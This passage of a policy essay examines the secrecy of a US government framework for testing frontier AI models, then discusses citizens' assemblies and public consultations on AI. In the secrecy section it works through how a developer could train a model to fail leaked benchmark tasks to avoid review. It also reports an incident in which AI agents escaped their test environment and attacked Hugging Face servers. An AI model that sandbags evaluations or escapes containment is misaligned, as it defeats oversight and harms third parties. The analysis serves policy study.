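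Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the unit's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and the director before that served only days.

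CAISI never had the legal protection that NRC commissioners or Federal Reserve governors have. It belonged to a department whose head the president can fire at will, so the move changes which presidential appointee supervises the testers. But if the reports are right, the testers now answer to Cairncross, who had already decided that the public should not see their work. According to Gizmodo, he was one of the officials who told the unit to stop publishing. His office also sent the letter refusing to release the framework.

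None of this proves that anyone has changed a finding. When a unit publishes its results, outsiders can compare them with its earlier work or with other testers' results, and its staff can point to them if someone presses for softer findings next time. Without publication, it would be hard to tell whether anyone had pressured the testers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who is sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, told reporters that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it.

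CAISSI still publishes some of its work. On 24 November it released a draft on test methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. ("SI" is super intelligence, and NIST is the standards institute that CAISSI belongs to.) Uplift is the extra help that a model gives someone with a task. For example, if 40 of 200 volunteers with a chatbot complete a difficult laboratory exercise, and only 20 of 200 without it do, the chatbot has raised the success rate from 10% to 20%. The consultation lets outside experts criticise how the government measures such effects, but they still cannot see the results when it tests a real model.

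### Why a government might keep its tests secret

There is a serious case for secrecy, especially in cybersecurity. A realistic test of whether a model can break into a power company's network has to include weaknesses like those in real networks, so publishing the test could give attackers a list of methods worth trying. Criminals or foreign spies would learn from detailed results which model to use for which job, or which one to steal. The choice of tests might also reveal what the NSA knows about other countries' cyber weapons, or which attacks American defenders have not thought of.

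Publishing a test can also ruin it, because developers might train their models on the questions. Developers usually want a high score, but here they might prefer a low one, since a high score leads to a government review.

Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, a model becomes "covered" if it solves at least 60, and a new model can solve 70. Twenty of the tasks leak, and the model can solve 14 of them. If the developer trains it to fail those 14, its score falls to 56 and it escapes review, although it is just as dangerous as before. As long as the other 80 tasks are secret, testers have a good chance of noticing, because the model would solve 70% of the secret tasks and none of the leaked ones. If all 100 leaked, the developer could spread the failures evenly across the tasks, and testers would not see this difference.

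Even here the case has limits, because the framework is voluntary. A developer that wants to avoid review can decline to take part, so it has little reason to cheat unless it fears the consequences of staying out. Some developers may fear those consequences after the export controls in June.

The response to an AI security incident in July also suggests that it is possible to publish useful information about dangerous cyber capabilities. During internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. According to Protect Democracy, METR and Redwood used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board and about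 700 had joined the attack. Other developers could learn from these accounts, but they can't tell whether the government's framework tests for the same failure. Describing a past attack is safer than publishing tests still in use, though, so the incident is a stronger argument for releasing test findings than for releasing test questions.

### What the argument covers

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Protect Democracy makes the same distinction in its lawsuit, which does not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. Sorting the material this way, the case for secrecy is strong for some of it and weak for much of the rest:

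| Material | Case for withholding it | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in current use | Strong | Methods and retired questions |
| Detailed results on a model's cyber skills | Strong while the weaknesses it can exploit are open | The overall conclusion, and the details later |
| The exact threshold | Moderate | A plain description of the capability that triggers review |
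| Names of trusted partners | Moderate | How many there are, what kinds, and how officials chose them |
| Which models officials reviewed, and what they decided | Weak | A list with dates and outcomes |
| Procedures and companies' duties | Weak | Nearly everything except the security of particular sites |
| Legal authority | Very weak | The law or power that officials rely on |

Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide than whether to publish the test questions. A developer who knew that the threshold was 60 could aim for 59, much as restaurant scores in San Diego seem to have been nudged from 89 to 90. But without the questions, the surest way to do that would be to make the model worse at cyberattacks in general, which would be good for public safety. Publishing the threshold would be riskier if public tests were similar enough to the secret ones for developers to practise on.

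The case for publishing the names of trusted partners is also mixed. The government says it drew up the list from companies' confidential customer lists, and a partner with early access to a powerful hacking tool would be an obvious target for thieves. Publishing the selection criteria instead of the names would avoid both problems and still let outsiders ask whether a hospital network or a small open-source project had a fair chance of qualifying.

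Outcomes matter most to ordinary people and should be among the easiest things to release. A notice could read: "The government tested this model for 21 days in October. Testers found that it could help skilled attackers. The developer added safeguards before release, and the government tested them again." Users would learn that a review had taken place and what it had changed, without the notice revealing much that would help an attacker.

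The NRC publishes the rule under which it withholds security findings at nuclear plants, so people can debate the rule without seeing the findings. The administration has not published a comparable rule for its AI tests, although the exemptions it claimed in court give some idea of its reasoning.

### Do the largest companies benefit?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to The Next Web. Critics argue that this gave the largest companies a lasting advantage, because they know what the government will ask for and can plan a release around it. People in the industry told Semafor that smaller companies that officials did not brief may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. Those companies would lose business if customers come to prefer models that the government has examined. Some open-source developers told Nolan that they feared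 this kind of "government-approved" label.

Some of the evidence points the other way. Although review is a privilege, it can also delay a release by a month and keep a company's own staff from using its best model. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be outside the framework. The exemption for open-weight models may also help companies trying to catch up. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that a variety of smaller companies attended the August meeting alongside large ones such as Microsoft and Nvidia, but Stan reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks.

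Unequal access is well established, but its effect on competition is uncertain. Wagner and colleagues found a similar imbalance at the Environmental Protection Agency, where industry had most of the contact with officials before a proposed rule appeared. But the EPA eventually published its rules, so everyone else had a chance to comment.

This falls well short of the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss require. Outsiders can't compare the draft that the three companies saw with the final version, so they can't tell whether the companies' comments weakened it. There is no public evidence that the companies asked for secrecy. OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened in the week before the government told CAISI to stop publishing. The government's export controls had also kept two of the most advanced models from Anthropic, another of the three, off the open market for more than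 two weeks, which would be surprising if the companies had captured the government.

Releasing the draft, the companies' comments and the final text would let the public test the suspicion of capture. If the comments asked for looser definitions and the final text adopted them, that suspicion would be much stronger. If the government rejected those requests, publication would be its best defence. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that this kind of secrecy invites both corruption and avoidable mistakes. Such mistakes can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. An outside expert might have spotted a problem in a seven-page document with two undefined conditions in an afternoon.

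### Auditors by the end of the year

On 29 September Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. More than a month later, ABC News noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept them.

The White House has since set some deadlines. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

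These deadlines are easy to understand, and in January anyone will be able to ask whether each company has an auditor. But the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may not settle what the auditors will check. The companies are also hiring their own auditors, which is the conflict of interest that the Federation of American Scientists wanted to remove by having a clearinghouse assign them. Auditors could partly make up for the government's silence by publishing their findings. If they reported only to the company and the White House, the public would know that another check existed but not its results.

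### What polls can tell us about confidence

In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. The survey came four months before the executive order, so the secrecy of the framework cannot explain the result. Confidence was already low in August 2024, when Pew found that 62% had little or none.

People may lack confidence in the government because they expect it to regulate too little, because they expect it to regulate too much, or because they think officials don't understand the technology. In the 2024 survey, 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough, and 21% that it would go too far. This suggests that many of those who lacked confidence wanted stronger oversight, but it does not show that they wanted more openness or would trust a regulator that published more.

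A fall in confidence after August 2026 would not be good evidence that secrecy lowered it either. The Hugging Face attack only weeks earlier, or the accord and midterm election that autumn, could also have caused the fall, and many people have probably never heard of the framework. Party loyalty could also hide an effect of secrecy, as it hid effects in the surveys about the Federal Reserve and the FDA.

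An experiment would be more useful. Researchers could describe the government's reviews to everyone in a sample, then randomly divide them into three groups. They would tell the first group that the rules are secret, the second that the rules are public but the test questions are secret, and the third nothing more. If the second group trusted the reviews about as much as the third, and the first trusted them much less, that would suggest people accept secret test questions but not secret rules. Researchers should also ask participants what they think a completed review means, because people who take it as proof that a model is safe may trust it for the wrong reason.

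## Citizens' panels and public consultations on AI

Citizens' panels, also called citizens' assemblies, give a few people enough time and help to understand difficult government documents, rather than making the documents easier to read. Organisers choose members partly by lottery so that the panel resembles the population. Experts brief the members, who then discuss the subject and make recommendations. Belgium held a panel on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU, in which 60 randomly selected people met for three weekends.

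Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, are closer to experiments. A sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and answers the questionnaire again. A control group answers the questionnaire both times without deliberating, so researchers can tell whether the discussions changed people's minds or opinion was shifting anyway. The first global deliberative poll involved more than 6,300 people from 32 countries, according to Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy.

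### Twenty-nine residents and an 80% rule

In spring 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked a group of residents how it should use AI. According to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, by the German campaign group Mehr Demokratie, organisers posted 15,000 letters and hand-delivered about 250 more to social services and carers to reach people without permanent addresses. From those who replied, they chose a group of 29 that resembled the county's population. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number as 40.

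The assembly's members spent about 40 hours together over three weekends. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reported that each received $500 and that organisers provided childcare. The radio station's reporting on local officials' use of ChatGPT had helped prompt the assembly. Some members arrived unsure what a language model was, while others worked in AI. Members heard from university professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway.

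They also saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including licence plate cameras and a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Several were surprised to learn that these tools were in daily use, and one asked why the group was meeting if the county had already gone ahead.

The members' questions are the best evidence that they understood the subject. Al Hleileh, who runs a company in the field and spoke to the group, recalled that they asked whether a system could be wrong in a particular case, what would happen to their data if a supplier were sold, and who was accountable when an algorithm influenced a decision. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15% in an audit, while others argued that 5% was more appropriate. Members could debate these limits because most people can imagine 15 wrong answers in 100,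 whereas hardly any of them could have debated a threshold of 10^25 operations in the same way.

Thirty-five recommendations passed an anonymous vote that required 80% support. Members wanted people to make all final decisions and staff to disclose when they used AI to answer residents' emails. They also proposed an oversight board of independent experts, community members and county employees, which would classify each system by risk and plan its audits. A proposal that AI should not replace whole departments or types of job got 79%, one vote short if all 29 members voted.

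The county council had promised in advance to respond to the recommendations. It received the final report on 8 July, and *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported the council's recognition of the assembly a few days later. There has been no sign since then that the council has adopted any of the recommendations.

### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

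The Swiss assembly of November 2025 had a broader subject and came with no such promise. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 filled in a questionnaire. Only 177 of these, about 2.5% of those contacted, were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from the 177, adjusting the odds so that the assembly would better match the population.

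The adjustment lowered the share of people with a university-level education from about 49% of the volunteers to 37.5% of the final members. But the draw could only correct for characteristics the organisers had measured. People who give up two weekends to talk about AI may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as how much they trust institutions.

Members spent the first day learning how AI works and questioning two national politicians. After further expert hearings, they chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a new federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a label for work made by people. They also wanted citizens to help assess whether the authorities were carrying out the national AI strategy. The organisers presented the proposals as material for future debate, and no public authority had committed to answering them.

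In an exit survey, 39 members reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. Without a control group, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the assembly. Neither the Swiss nor the Snohomish organisers seem to have published a test of how much members learned. FIDE North America, an outside organisation, was due to evaluate the Snohomish assembly, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*.

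Unlike both assemblies, a deliberative poll in October 2025 had control groups. For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on software that helps make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. Within months, the law was being replaced. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that a lawsuit led to a pause in enforcement and that a policy work group's proposal became the basis for the replacement. According to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026), the work group wanted organisations to tell the public in plain language what part AI had played in an important decision. It is hard to trace whether the poll influenced any of this.

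### Who answers an open consultation

Governments more often publish a document and invite anyone to comment. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such consultations on AI:

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models that anyone can download and modify | A national AI roadmap | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for | About five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | About two months in 2023 |
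| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of those published |
| What the government showed afterwards | A report that mentioned the consultation but not how it had affected the conclusions | A final roadmap six days after closing, with no changes marked | A response that linked comments to planned actions |

The American consultation drew roughly one comment per million people. The notice asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. Many individual commenters already had a stake in the debate over open models. In Colombia, officials released the draft roadmap two days before the consultation began but did not attach it to the announcement, and one commenter complained of having trouble finding it.

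Australia did more, adding a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of smaller meetings, though it did not release details of who attended. Its consultation overlapped with a public inquiry into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that had wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts. This overlap may have made people more willing to comment. Afterwards the government set up a temporary expert group, partly in response to submissions asking for specialised oversight.

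Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, whose published response let readers connect some comments with later decisions. But the general pattern matches what Wagner and colleagues found at the EPA, where a process open to everyone mostly drew people who already knew the agency. Aaronson and Moreno also cite an OECD survey in which only 32% of people across its member countries thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

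Opinion polls reach a more typical sample, but they give only broad indications of what people would think of particular proposals, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. A panel combines some of a poll's breadth with time to learn. A consultation still has advantages. For example, an engineer who has spotted a mistake in a draft rule can send in a comment, whereas a lottery is very unlikely to choose that engineer for a panel.

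### People who were not in the room

Snohomish County has more than 800,000 residents, so almost all of them learned about AI from the assembly secondhand or not at all. A panel benefits the wider public only if people hear about its conclusions and have some reason to believe them.

Oregon has tested one way to pass a citizens' panel's conclusions on to the public. Starting in 2010, panels of about two dozen voters spent several days studying a ballot measure and then wrote a one-page statement, which the state printed in the pamphlet it sends to voters. In *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Kristinn Már and John Gastil found in experiments that reading such statements made people's factual beliefs about the measures more accurate, largely regardless of party. The panel members served as intermediaries but had no career or client in the field. Voters could use the statement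 immediately because they were about to vote, whereas readers of a panel's report on AI evaluations would rarely have a decision to make.

A panel's conclusions can also change opinions. In *Can Deliberative Minipublics Influence Public Opinion?* (2018), Sean Ingham and Ines Levin told some people in a national sample of Americans what a panel had concluded, and their views moved closer to the panel's.

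Trust in a government that convenes a citizens' panel depends heavily on whether it follows the panel's advice. In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested this with 3,102 people in Belgium. When the government adopted the panel's recommendations in full, political support was higher than when elected representatives decided alone. When it did not adopt them, support was lower than if representatives had decided without a panel. An AI regulator that only wants to appear to listen might therefore keep more public support by not convening a panel.

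None of these experiments tested whether people would trust a panel more than a body of technical experts, which is the comparison that matters most for AI. People may trust a panel's verdict on a local road or a sentencing law more than its verdict on whether a model could help someone make a virus. They might reasonably want scientists to decide that question and citizens to decide how much risk is acceptable. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, is more confident and concludes from three American case studies that people will accept the outcomes of deliberative bodies, as long as the bodies are representative and accountable. But these case studies can't show what the same people would have thought of an expert's decision.

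### Small numbers, and who sets the agenda

A panel of only 29 people could easily be unrepresentative by chance. If 45% of a county's residents supported a proposal, 29 people chosen at random would still have a majority in favour nearly three times in ten. Snohomish's 80% rule guards well against this. If residents were evenly divided, the chance that at least 24 of 29 would support a given proposal is about 1 in 3,700. But this calculation assumes that members make up their minds independently, and a panel exists so that they can influence one another. One persuasive member or a slanted briefing could move the whole group.

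Another answer is to make panels bigger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that AI can summarise small-group discussions among tens of thousands of people while preserving minority views. The public would then have to trust the summary, which an AI company's own model might have written. In another article, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that AI can also fake public opinion. This is a greater danger for open consultations than for panels that meet in person.

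Organisers also have a lot of power over what members discuss. In Snohomish, Jessica Rhodes, who worked at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. The organisers replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controlled. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations outside the sessions, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix.

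The Swiss members had more freedom to choose their issues, and their proposals included more money for sports clubs and theatre. These may be sensible ways to limit the time people spend with chatbots, but they would be little help to a regulator that wanted advice on testing models. A narrow question gives officials answers they can use, but it also lets them exclude awkward subjects, so members need some way to add to the agenda, as Rhodes did.

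### Who writes the briefing

Members can judge whether a speaker seems fair, but they have trouble noticing what every speaker has left out. In Switzerland, a professor from EPFL's AI centre gave the main introduction to AI. The assembly later proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL first among its examples. The members may well have reached this view on their own, since 57% of people in the earlier survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, which shows that they didn't feel pushed, but subtle influence could have produced the same score.

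Companies have an obvious interest in the results of consultations about their products. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and three other companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefings for balance and accuracy. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical or financial uses if the agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action.

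Outside vetting is a reasonable protection against a biased text, but it offers less protection against a biased choice of question. The forum asked how companies should develop and deploy agents, and its findings are useful to firms that want to sell agents. A forum on whether a regulator should be able to take agents off the market would have been more awkward for those firms.

Excluding interested parties altogether also creates a problem, because members cannot question them. To protect the assembly's independence, Snohomish's executive did not let county staff take part. Several members wanted to question the people whose work they were writing rules for, and a councillor who had supported the assembly agreed that staff should have been there. Members could have heard from staff and their critics in the same session, and called further witnesses when the two disagreed.

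### A standing panel for an AI regulator

A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent UK citizens' assembly on AI and society. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*.

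A regulator could use such a panel to improve its public summaries before release. Officials could quiz ordinary readers on each draft, and the panel could then examine the wrong answers and suggest changes. Each quiz would need new readers. Panel members couldn't stand in for the public, because after 40 hours of briefings they would be used to terms like "evaluation awareness".

The members' growing knowledge would be more useful for judgements that involve values. They could advise on how long the public should wait for a safer model, or whether officials had given good enough reasons for keeping a finding secret. The regulator could commit to answering each recommendation in writing within, say, 60 days, and to giving reasons for any refusal. Members should also write their own public report. The Bank of England, by contrast, writes the account of what it did with its panels' views.

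A panel would be too slow to rule on individual models. The American framework allows the government up to 30 days with a model before release, and the Snohomish panel needed three weekends to consider one county's use of AI. Panel members could set out general principles in advance, and officials could explain afterwards how they had applied them.

A citizens' panel could not verify the tests of AI models. Its members could not tell whether a model had deliberately failed a cybersecurity task or whether a benchmark had missed the skill that mattered, and most would lack the security clearance to see the questions. They would have to rely on auditors and independent researchers. If the regulator also chose the panel's members, topics and speakers, the panel's approval would be weak evidence that the regulator had stayed independent of industry. An independent organiser could instead select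 the members by lottery and choose the speakers, with a budget that the regulator could not cut after a critical report.
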